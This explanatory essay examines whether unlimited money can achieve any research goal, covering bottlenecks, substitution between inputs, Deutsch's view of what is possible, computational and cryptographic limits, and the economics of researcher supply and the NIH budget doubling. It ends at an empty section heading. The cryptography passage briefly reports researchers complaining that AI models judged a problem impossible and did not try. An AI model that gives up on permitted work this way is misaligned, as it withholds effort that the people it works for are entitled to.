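# Can unlimited funding buy any research goal? The limits of money in science and engineering

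## What it would mean to buy a research goal

Governments, companies, charities and wealthy individuals pay for research because they want particular results, such as a vaccine, a reactor or a machine that does something no machine has done before. A research goal is a stated technical or scientific result with a test for whether anyone has reached it. Spending has a mixed record of producing such results. The United States paid for an atomic bomb and had one within a few years, and in the 1960s it paid for a Moon landing and achieved it. Governments have funded fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Decades of cancer research have produced cures for some cancers but not others. Some people conclude from the bomb and the Moon landing that a big enough budget could achieve any goal, while others conclude from fusion that more spending doesn't make discoveries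 come sooner. The same disagreement now underlies forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI).

Part of the trouble is that "could unlimited money achieve this?" runs together at least four claims:

1. Possibility: nothing in nature or logic rules the goal out.
2. Price: some finite sum, spent in some way, would reach it.
3. Deadline: some finite sum would reach it by a given date.
4. Buyer: this particular buyer, knowing what it knows, could spend the sum so as to reach the goal by that date.

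Each claim implies those above it but none of those below it. The example of a locked safe shows this. In *Ability and possibility*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Suppose the safe holds a letter, its lock takes six digits, and nobody can cut through the walls without burning the letter.

Suppose first that the lock seals itself for good after three wrong tries, that no instrument can read it from outside, and that the only person who knew the combination has died without writing it down. Opening the safe is still possible, because one of the million combinations works and is easy to dial. But money can't buy the letter inside, because everyone has the same three-in-a-million chance of finding that combination, however rich they are.

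If the lock instead accepts any number of tries, at ten seconds each, working through all million combinations takes about 116 days. Maisy can hire people to turn the dial in shifts around the clock. At $20 an hour, their wages come to at most about $56,000, and the door is certain to open. She can therefore buy the letter, but no amount of money can guarantee it by Friday, because the safe has only one dial and extra workers wouldn't speed up the search.

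Finally, suppose a retired locksmith across town can open this model by ear, tonight, for $300. Then a modest sum is enough to open the lock, even on a tight deadline. But thirty people advertise the same skill, twenty-nine of them are bluffing, and Maisy cannot tell which one is not. She cannot hire them all, because a clumsy attempt would jam the lock forever. So although paying the right person would work, she has no way to identify that person.

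Schwarz uses two terms to describe this last gap. A person can do something "effectively" if some choice open to her would bring it about, and "transparently" if she also knows which choice that is. Maisy can effectively open the safe, since she is able to dial the right digits, but she can't do it transparently because she doesn't know what they are. The deadline claim requires only effective ability, while the buyer claim requires transparent ability. John Wentworth (2020) makes the same distinction in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He writes that there is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would cure cancer in five years, but Jeff Bezos doesn't know what it is or whom to trust about it.

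Transparent ability requires a way of spending that leads to the answer and some grounds for believing that it does. The buyer doesn't need to know the answer in advance, or nobody could fund research on purpose. With the patient lock, Maisy still doesn't know the combination, but she knows a procedure that is sure to find it. A drug company with a list of compounds and a reliable test is in a similar position if one of the compounds works.

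### Constraints, obstacles and bottlenecks

A resource constraint is a limit that can be relaxed by buying more of something, such as staff, equipment or computing power. A fundamental obstacle is a limit that spending alone can't relax, either because the goal is impossible or because needed knowledge is missing. The wages of the people turning the dial are a resource constraint, and the dead man's combination is a fundamental obstacle. Missing knowledge may be only a temporary obstacle. If someone finds a note with the six digits in a drawer, they can get the letter for free, and the money spent earlier will not have helped.

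A bottleneck is the scarcest needed input, the one whose increase would raise output. Wentworth explains it with the Haber process, the industrial reaction that combines one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen to make two of ammonia. A few grams of hydrogen and several tons of nitrogen produce only a few grams of ammonia. Adding another million tons of nitrogen does not raise the yield, because three grams of hydrogen can react with only about fourteen grams of nitrogen. Wentworth calls the hydrogen constraint taut and the nitrogen constraint slack.

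Which input is the bottleneck depends on how much of the others is available. Wentworth's second example is a medieval bookmaker who needs twelve sheepskins and thirty days of copying for each book. With only twelve skins, the shop can make one book, however many copyists it has. If it receives tens of thousands of skins, the copyists become the limit. Similarly, a research programme with abundant funding will tend to run short of whatever money could not supply.

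The ammonia example shows that something money cannot buy can become the bottleneck. Wentworth goes further and suggests that knowledge usually is the bottleneck, starting from an annual income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That may be true for a person working alone on cheap experiments, but it is hard to believe of particle physics, where researchers need a collider even if they know exactly which collision to look for.

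When inputs trade on a market, one way to find out which constraint is taut is to ask how much an extra unit of each input would add. In the aspirin example of *Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, an extra mole (the chemist's unit of quantity) of one ingredient yields far more additional aspirin than an extra mole of the other. Another way is to look at prices, since people pay a lot for whatever is limiting them. *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator* proposes comparing returns on investment in medieval China and Europe to see where capital was scarcer. Neither method helps much with a missing idea, because it has no market price and nobody can order one more unit of it.

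### How far money can stand in for what it cannot buy

Nitrogen cannot replace hydrogen at all in making ammonia, but research inputs can usually replace one another to some extent. A laboratory without a good theory can run more experiments, and one without a brilliant chemist may be able to make do with ten competent ones. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which a buyer minimising costs increases the use of the other input relative to it. An elasticity of zero means the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as with ammonia, and a higher number means easier replacement.

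A standard equation turns this into a statement about ceilings. Let M stand for everything money buys at once, and K for what it cannot buy, such as a missing idea or sound judgement about which question to ask. Research output Y is then

Y = (aM^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the purchasable inputs and r fixes the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought this "constant elasticity of substitution" function into economics in 1961, according to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020).

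If a = 0.5 and r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5, and with K held at 1 the equation becomes Y = 2M/(M + 1). When M is 1, output is 1. Ten times the money brings output to about 1.82 and a hundred times to 1.98, but no amount brings it to 2. Because r is negative, the money term, here one half divided by M, shrinks toward zero as M grows, so K alone sets the limit on output. Doubling K to 2 with M at 10 raises output to 3.33.

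The ceiling rises quickly as substitution gets easier and disappears at an elasticity of 1. The table shows output for different amounts of M, with a held at 0.5 and K at 1.

| Elasticity | r | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 23.6 | 32 |
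| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 250,500 | none |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the equation becomes Y = M^a × K^(1 − a), which here is the square root of M. Output can grow without limit, but returns diminish so steeply that a tenfold gain requires a hundredfold increase in spending. K is still essential, because Y is zero whenever K is zero. Only above 1 can money produce output without K. At an elasticity of 2, a programme with no K still produces a quarter of M.

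In the M = 2 column, doubling the budget raises output by 33 per cent if output can never double, and by 41 per cent if output has no ceiling. These two cases are hard to tell apart when budgets have varied only by a factor of two, but they differ enormously once spending grows a millionfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies the same equation to AI research with computing power as the fixed input, raises this problem about existing estimates. They often come from settings where the ratio of inputs varied about twofold, and forecasters then extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude.

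In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured research output by American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated the elasticity of substitution between research equipment and researchers at 0.7 to 0.8. If the two inputs had equal weights, a funder who kept adding staff but never bought another instrument would hit a ceiling between 5 and 16 times the starting output. They concluded that equipment had been the scarce input. The bottleneck was therefore also a resource constraint, and spending on instruments would have eased it.

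The answer can also depend on how researchers define the inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies and estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour at 2.58. At that value, adding more of one input can raise output without limit even if the other is fixed. When they counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero, which means the inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions and the scarcer one limits output.

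None of these figures is the elasticity between M and K. Equipment, staff and computing power are all for sale, and Whitfill and Wu based their estimates on how companies changed their mix of inputs as relative prices changed. That method doesn't work for K, because its inputs have no price. So the equation shows what optimists and pessimists about money disagree on, but it doesn't give the value of the elasticity.

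There is also a serious objection to treating any ceiling as permanent. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and Forethought adopts the economist Charles Jones's explanation that when one input suddenly becomes plentiful, people have no good use for the surplus at first but later invent methods that suit it. There may also be several ways to reach a goal, and a funder needs only the one that depends least on the scarce input. On this view, each ceiling applies only to a particular method, and a rich and patient funder can pay people to look for another. The objection is weaker when there is a deadline, because finding a new method takes time.

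Jones's own recent work points the other way. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a long list of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Even if every task but one is available in infinite quantity, total output only equals the output of the remaining task. They call such tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A new method overcomes the ceiling only if it supplies or removes every weak link, and nobody can guarantee that in advance.

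### Unlimited money in a finite world

Even where the equation sets no upper limit, M has one. Money is a claim on work or materials, and the world has a limited amount of each. If a government offered every plasma physicist on Earth ten times their present salary, it would draw them away from other projects, but there would be no more of them the next day. Over the years, high pay might attract students to the field and high prices might lead to new mines and power stations, but on any given day M is limited by the people, energy and materials that exist.

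This also puts a condition on the price claim, since a finite sum can be more than the world could ever pay. If Maisy's lock had forty digits instead of six, the number of combinations would still be finite, and anyone could work out the price of the search from the price per try. But even with a billion identical safes, and a billion combinations tested on each every second, the search would take about 300 trillion years. "Unlimited funding" can sensibly mean only that the buyer may have as much as it likes of whatever is available.

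Money can therefore fail in several ways. The goal may be impossible under the laws of nature or logic. If it is possible, capable researchers may be so scarce that extra money does little except raise their pay, or each advance may cost more than the last until the world cannot afford the next one. An affordable goal may still miss its date if the steps must be done in sequence. Finally, buyers with enough money and time may give both to the wrong people because they cannot identify the right ones.

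## Goals that no sum of money can reach

No amount of money or time can achieve an impossible goal. The physicist David Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (quoted in *Travelling at the speed of light*, in/congruent, 2023) that every conceivable transformation of physical objects is either forbidden by the laws of nature, as faster-than-light communication is, or achievable with the right knowledge.

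Deutsch argues by contradiction. Suppose no law of nature forbade some transformation, yet no amount of knowledge could make it achievable. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. He holds that every regularity has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption.

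*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) gives a more exact definition. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain the ability to do it again. Deutsch calls a lack of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, which doesn't make a task impossible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a claim about what will happen, whereas Deutsch's is about what could. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He says this could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it, or people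 might be able to develop it and never do so. Deutsch's argument, if sound, rules out the first case, because only a law of physics could make endless effort fail. But he accepts that something possible may never happen.

### Possible, but when and for whom?

Neither idea is much help in setting a budget. Bostrom allows that the choice of what research to fund may bring some capabilities sooner, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway, perhaps once better instruments have made them achievable with very little effort. On this view, money only makes things happen earlier, and the conjecture doesn't specify when a capability will arrive, how much sooner funding would bring it, or what that would cost.

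Deutsch's dichotomy seems at first to cover price and deadline, because in his book he applies it to transformations "in a given time with given resources". Resources can decide whether a task is possible. In one of his examples, a machine turns hydrogen into a larger mass of gold, and the extra mass has to come from energy. Making two grams of gold from one gram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 9 × 10^13 joules, or about 25 million kilowatt-hours, however the machine is designed.

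But the dichotomy still includes the condition "given the right knowledge", and it sets no limit on how long that knowledge takes to find. By this standard, Maisy's safe can be opened in under a minute at no cost, even in the version where nobody alive knows the combination. Under Deutsch's rule, missing knowledge is never a permanent obstacle, but finding it can easily take longer than a particular funder will be around.

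Deutsch also defines wealth unusually, as the set of transformations that someone could perform without generating new knowledge. He thinks it has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge. By that definition, a billionaire who doesn't know the combination lacks the wealth to open the safe.

### Is the dichotomy a tautology?

The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* argues that when Deutsch says people can solve any problem if they know how, he means that the laws of physics are the only barriers to knowledge. This answers the obvious objection that his statement sounds like a tautology. Deutsch made much the same claim about barriers to the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*.

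That claim has content, but the argument from regularities does little to support it. Suppose exactly one molecule would cure some disease, there are far too many molecules to test, and nothing known about the disease or the other molecules hints at which one it is. A chemist who knew the formula could make the cure, so it is achievable given the right knowledge, but this doesn't show that anyone could ever learn the formula. Applying the dichotomy to the search itself shows only that people could find the molecule if they knew how to find it, which again leaves open whether they could ever learn how.

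Deutsch could answer that if nobody can ever find the molecule, this too must follow from the laws of nature. But then every permanent failure would count as "forbidden by the laws of nature", and the dichotomy could never turn out to be false. The dichotomy is more useful as a standard for sceptics' arguments. Deutsch writes that a valid argument for impossibility must ultimately rely on some law of nature, and he complains that disputes over controlled fusion, quantum computers and immortality have so far relied more on intuition.

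### Physics, logic and cost

Perpetual motion is the standard example of a goal that physical law rules out. Deutsch compares two explanations of why such a machine fails. The first is that a particular axle exerts too small a torque on a wheel. This may be true, but an inventor who understood nothing else could waste years, and a rich backer's money, on modifications. The second is that the machine would violate a conservation law. No machine can supply energy forever without an outside source, so every redesign will fail too.

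Other goals are logically impossible. Programmers would like a tool that could examine any program and its input and report correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that nobody can build one. Suppose somebody had such a tool, called H. They could use it to write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports it will do. H is wrong about D, so a tool that is always right cannot exist.

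The proof rules out only a tool that works on every program. Some software already settles the question for many programs, and a funder who wants more of it is asking for something possible. Deutsch argues that the result depends on physics rather than logic, because physical laws determine what computers can do. Under different laws, some device might answer questions that no Turing machine can. Even then, a version of the same argument would show that no such device could predict the behaviour of every device of its own kind.

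A third group of goals breaks no law of physics or logic but costs more than anyone could pay. Many ciphers use 256-bit keys, and trying every possible key would mean testing 2^256 of them, or about 1.2 × 10^77. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. An ordinary computer gives off at least this much heat for each key it steps through, because its counter changes at least one bit at each step and erases that bit's old value.

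If the computer runs at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, each step uses at least 2.9 × 10^−23 joules, and the whole count uses about 3 × 10^54 joules. A colder computer would need a refrigerator, which uses energy of its own. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the count would take its entire output for almost 3 × 10^20 years, about twenty billion times the present age of the universe. That energy would be enough only to count the keys, not to test them. Still, no law of nature forbids the count. Converting the mass of about 19 million Suns into energy would supply enough, and the galaxy contains far more mass than that.

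The calculation assumes that the computer erases information, since Landauer's limit applies only to erasure. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle count using much less energy. But even a billion such machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need nearly 4 × 10^51 years to go through them all.

Quantum search also reduces the energy needed. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs roughly the square root of the number of tries, here about 2^128 steps. At Landauer's minimum energy per step, the search would use only 10^16 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in under four months. Time is then the harder limit, because at a billion steps a second the search would take about 10^22 years. Dividing it among a billion quantum computers would make it only about 32,000 times faster.

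More importantly, these figures are the price of trying every key, which an attacker who finds a mathematical flaw in the cipher doesn't have to do. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described how researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used a model called Claude Mythos to find flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither flaw has a practical impact on today's computer systems. In one prompt, the researchers complained that the models tended to think the problem was impossible and so didn't try.

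### How anyone knows that an obstacle is fundamental

The conservation of energy could have turned out to be false. Deutsch recalls that experiments in the 1920s seemed to show energy vanishing in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that unknown particles were carrying the energy away. Physicists kept the law because these particles, now called antineutrinos, soon helped to explain other observations, while nobody found a good explanation in which energy was lost. Anyone who funds a perpetual motion machine is therefore betting against a principle that has survived serious attempts to find exceptions.

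Many supposed barriers have much weaker support, as computer scientists found in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n^2, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to check. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take time proportional to n^3.

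Decades of work sped up both methods, but only by factors too small to change the exponents. Researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems were also hard. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and colleagues called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

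Eight months later she helped refute both hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995.

Besides the failed attempts, the evidence for the barrier included proofs that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could do no better. Those proofs are still correct, but the new algorithms are of a different kind. Researchers had also found many reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another. These had made the hypotheses look safer, because a fast method for one of the harder problems would also have solved 3SUM or shortest paths quickly, and nobody had found one. But the reductions also meant that a single discovery could disprove many hypotheses at once. Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to a question about triangles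 in sparse networks, and a faster method for one version of that question was enough to speed up both.

It is not clear that more money would have led to the discovery sooner. The method adapts an algorithm for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. It computes only the entries of the product that are needed and shares intermediate results among them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. The discovery was also unplanned. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal AI model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, and the model found the algorithm instead. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Before the end of October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave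 a simpler proof with weaker exponents.

The gain so far is negligible for anyone who wants faster software. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. Halving the steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even these figures leave out the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". They are sure that the exponents can come down further, but for now a funder would get nothing useful from the removal of this barrier.

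Other hypotheses of the same type have not been refuted, including one about CNF-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that researchers had long known fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths in certain more powerful models of computation, but know of none for CNF-SAT. That is some reason to take the CNF-SAT barrier more seriously, though it isn't a proof.

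### Buying an answer and buying the preferred answer

A goal can also be out of reach because the funder wants a particular answer and that answer is false. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by AI agents, that it does not. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without bound, even though the total energy stays finite.

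No budget could therefore have bought a proof that solutions always stay smooth under smooth forces, but funding could have bought an answer to whether they do. OpenAI funded work on both possibilities by giving the proof and disproof versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Its result does not cover a fluid with no outside force on it, so a proof of smoothness might still exist in that case.

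Something similar had happened in July 2026 with the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one set of polynomials can undo the effect of another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Because the conjecture is false, no amount of funding could have produced a proof, though money spent on trying to prove it may have led to other useful mathematics.

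A funder may be unable to get an answer to a question, even if either a yes or a no would do. Logicians have shown that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. In applied research an answer is usually easier to get, but the funder often cares a great deal which one it is. A drug company can pay for a trial to find out whether a compound works, but if it doesn't, the company can only pay to test another.

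## Extra money and the supply of researchers

Even when a goal is possible, people have to do the work, and most of a research budget goes on paying them. New researchers take years to train, however high the pay. In the United States, a doctorate takes roughly four to eight years after a first degree.

The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, sets out the consequence in one line:

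E = N × w

Here E is spending on research and development (R&D), N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay, with other costs left out. A rise in E can raise N, w or both. If the number of researchers is fixed, all the extra money goes to higher pay. A single firm with a grant can still hire, but only by taking people from other firms, so the country does no more research than before.

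When Romer wrote, 1 per cent of American national income was about $100 billion a year. Spending that much more on R&D would have required 500,000 extra workers, at $200,000 to hire and equip each one.

### Higher pay or more staff

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, and the government raises the research budget by half, from $100 million to $150 million. How the extra money divides between higher pay and more researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. If that elasticity is s, spending the whole budget raises pay by a factor of 1.5^(1/(1 + s)).

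| Elasticity of supply | Average pay | Researchers | Increase in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | $131,000 | 1,145 | 14% |
| 1 | $122,500 | 1,225 | 22% |
| 2 | $114,500 | 1,310 | 31% |
| unlimited | $100,000 | 1,500 | 50% |

At a supply elasticity of 0.5, raises for the original 1,000 researchers take $31 million of the extra $50 million, and the other $19 million pays for 145 new researchers. An official who assumed salaries would stay the same would have expected 500 new researchers.

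Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compares the pay of American scientists and engineers, as recorded in a government household survey, with changes in federal R&D spending. That spending rose by 11 per cent relative to national income during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

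The pattern across occupations makes it less likely that pay rose for other reasons. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) listed aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those who gained from 1968 to 1994, the period Goolsbee studied. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not gain.

Goolsbee concluded that, because of these raises, the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If they are 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of the estimate, so a budget increase expected to produce 50 per cent more research would produce about 33 per cent more. If they are 30 per cent too high, it would produce about 38 per cent more. The loss is substantial, but most of the expected extra research still gets done. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money had gone into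 higher salaries, but Goolsbee wrote "a significant fraction" in his own summary.

Romer considers three replies from people who favour research subsidies. The first is that money also pays for equipment, which manufacturers can supply more quickly than universities can supply scientists. He answers that equipment makes up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending, so a government that wants more equipment should subsidise it directly. That would be sensible if equipment is the scarcer input, as Growiec and colleagues estimated. The second reply is that higher pay will eventually attract more people into science. Whether that helps depends on how long the funder can wait. The third is that a subsidy can move researchers from worse projects to better ones, even if their number stays the same.

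### Taking researchers from other work

A funder with a single goal may not care where its researchers come from. If it wants a vaccine, it can outbid other employers for the people it needs, taking them away from whatever they would have done instead. Goolsbee gives the example of computer manufacturers that receive no federal money but have to pay their electrical engineers more because they compete with defence projects for them.

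Tax credits offered by American states have had a similar effect. Daniel Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* covers the credits offered from 1981 to 2004. In the long run, each 1 per cent cut in the cost of R&D in a state raised R&D there by about 2.5 per cent, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. A state government could reasonably call this a success, although the credits added almost nothing to the country's research.

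Moving researchers between places is easier than moving them between subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied what it takes to get biomedical scientists to change topic, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. Most NIH grants support ideas that scientists propose themselves, but it also invites proposals on narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each.

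Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier publications and then looked at who applied. Similarity affected the decision to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

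Myers estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that scientists would want roughly $4 million to change their topic by 30 per cent, a common size of change in his data. He bases this on how they traded money against distance from their current topic. The $4 million is an expected sum, so a scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning would want a grant of about $16 million. None of the NIH's common grants is worth even $4 million.

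The change is also temporary. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, but both differences faded after four to five years.

However, Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, and he concludes that this may more than make up for the extra cost. But the competitions he studied were small. A funder with a hundred times as much to spend on one topic would soon run out of scientists already working close to it, and would then have to pay more to move others.

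### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this increase to judge what a similar surge would do in other fields. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the NIH's funding grew by 76 per cent in those five years, compared with 40 per cent in the whole of the previous decade. Adjusted for the prices of biomedical research, which were rising faster, it grew by 66 per cent.

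More of the increase went into the size of grants than into their number. The R01 is the NIH's main grant for an individual scientist and their team. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new R01 awards rose by 30 per cent, from 3,476 to 4,526, while their average value rose by 59 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from about $217,000 to $345,000.

Laboratories used the money to hire postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work on temporary contracts under a senior scientist. The number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. Immigration therefore provided the NIH with some of the researchers that American universities could not have trained in time.

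The new postdocs had poor prospects. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs had gone on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s to get academic research posts. They do not blame the doubling for all of this, since the average age at which scientists won their first R01 had been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005. They criticize the NIH for not using the extra money to do anything about it.

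The NIH budget was then almost flat in cash terms from 2004, and by 2007 inflation had cut its value by 6.6 per cent measured by consumer prices, or 10.9 per cent measured by research prices. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new R01 awards by 20 per cent. Scientists who feared for their laboratories sent in more proposals, so the share that succeeded fell from 24 to 16 per cent. The share that succeeded on the first attempt fell from 17 per cent in 2003 to 8 per cent. Scientists had to spend more time applying for money and had less left for reviewing their colleagues' applications.

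A fast expansion causes trouble for young researchers even if nobody cuts the budget afterwards. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model that economists normally apply to factories and machines. Suppose a field has 100,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, so that 5,000 newcomers keep the number steady. If funders want 120,000 scientists in four years, the field must take in 10,000 newcomers in the first year and 10,750 in the fourth. After that it needs only 6,000 a year to replace those who leave. Openings for newcomers fall by 44 per cent, although the field is larger than ever. If the same expansion takes twenty years, the yearly intake never goes above 6,950, and the drop at the end is small.

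Expanding quickly also adds to the cost. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption grows faster than the size of the change, and many economic models make it proportional to the square of the change. Under that rule, opening five laboratories in one year causes 25 times as much disruption as opening one, whereas opening one a year for five years causes five times as much in total.

The doubling's effect on scientific output is hard to measure. American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of the country's scientific papers even though their share of the basic research budget had grown. Most scientists nevertheless believe the doubling led to more discoveries, and Freeman and Van Reenen admit that, without knowing what would have happened otherwise, they can't rule out that the money led to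 more and better research. Bhaven Sampat, in *Doubling Down* (2024), calls the effects "mixed, at best" and adds that the NIH was under pressure to spend each year's money before the year ended.

### What a grant achieves when grants are plentiful

Marc Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, tried to make the missing comparison. He took scientists who won their first R01 either before the doubling, in 1995–97, or towards its end, in 2001–03. He matched each winner with about two scientists of the same sex who had similar publication records and worked at similar institutions but had not yet won an R01. He followed the work of the resulting 14,547 scientists for five years.

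Before the doubling, winners published 2.6 times as many papers as the scientists they were matched with. Towards its end they published 2.3 times as many, a fall of about 12 per cent. After adjustment for field, earlier grants and the year each scientist began publishing, the fall was 14 per cent for papers and 16 per cent for citations. Novelty, measured by new combinations of the keywords that librarians assign to papers, fell by 9 per cent.

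As the NIH's budget grew, its first-time awards rose from about 1,200 a year to more than 2,000. The winners' combined output rose steeply before levelling off after 2000, but the advantage that each grant gave its winner shrank.

Lerchenmueller thinks that scientists took fewer risks. When about one proposal in three is funded, a safe project has a good chance, so a strong applicant has little reason to propose an unusual one. As evidence, he found that the decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest. If the NIH had just funded weaker projects with the extra money, he would have expected similar declines at every level.

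The result calls for caution because it comes from a single working paper. The scientists in the comparison group also held other kinds of NIH funding, so the doubling may have helped them too. They published more in the later period, which would narrow the gap even if R01 grants worked as well as before.

The timing is a bigger problem. The first group of winners did much of their five years' work while the NIH's budget was growing at record speed. The second group's five years ended between 2006 and 2008, well into the squeeze, when scientists were busy rewriting proposals. The squeeze may therefore explain part of the decline. The comparison scientists lived through the same years, but most were still on training or postdoctoral contracts and may have been affected differently.

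Other studies compare large grants with small ones. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, matched fifteen years of grants to the publications of 12,720 researchers in Québec. Their estimates imply that a researcher with twice the funding published about 19 per cent more papers in health, 25 per cent more in natural science and engineering and 14 per cent more in the social sciences. But the estimates are fragile. Removing 60 outliers from the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers raised that group's figure from 25 to 90 per cent. The paper also cites Nag and colleagues (2013), who found among 720 American bioscientists that a 10 per cent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 per cent more articles.

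All of these estimates show diminishing returns in the number of papers, though they differ on how quickly returns fall. A funder can avoid some of the loss by giving smaller grants to more people, as long as there are other capable people to fund.

### One year, five years, twenty years

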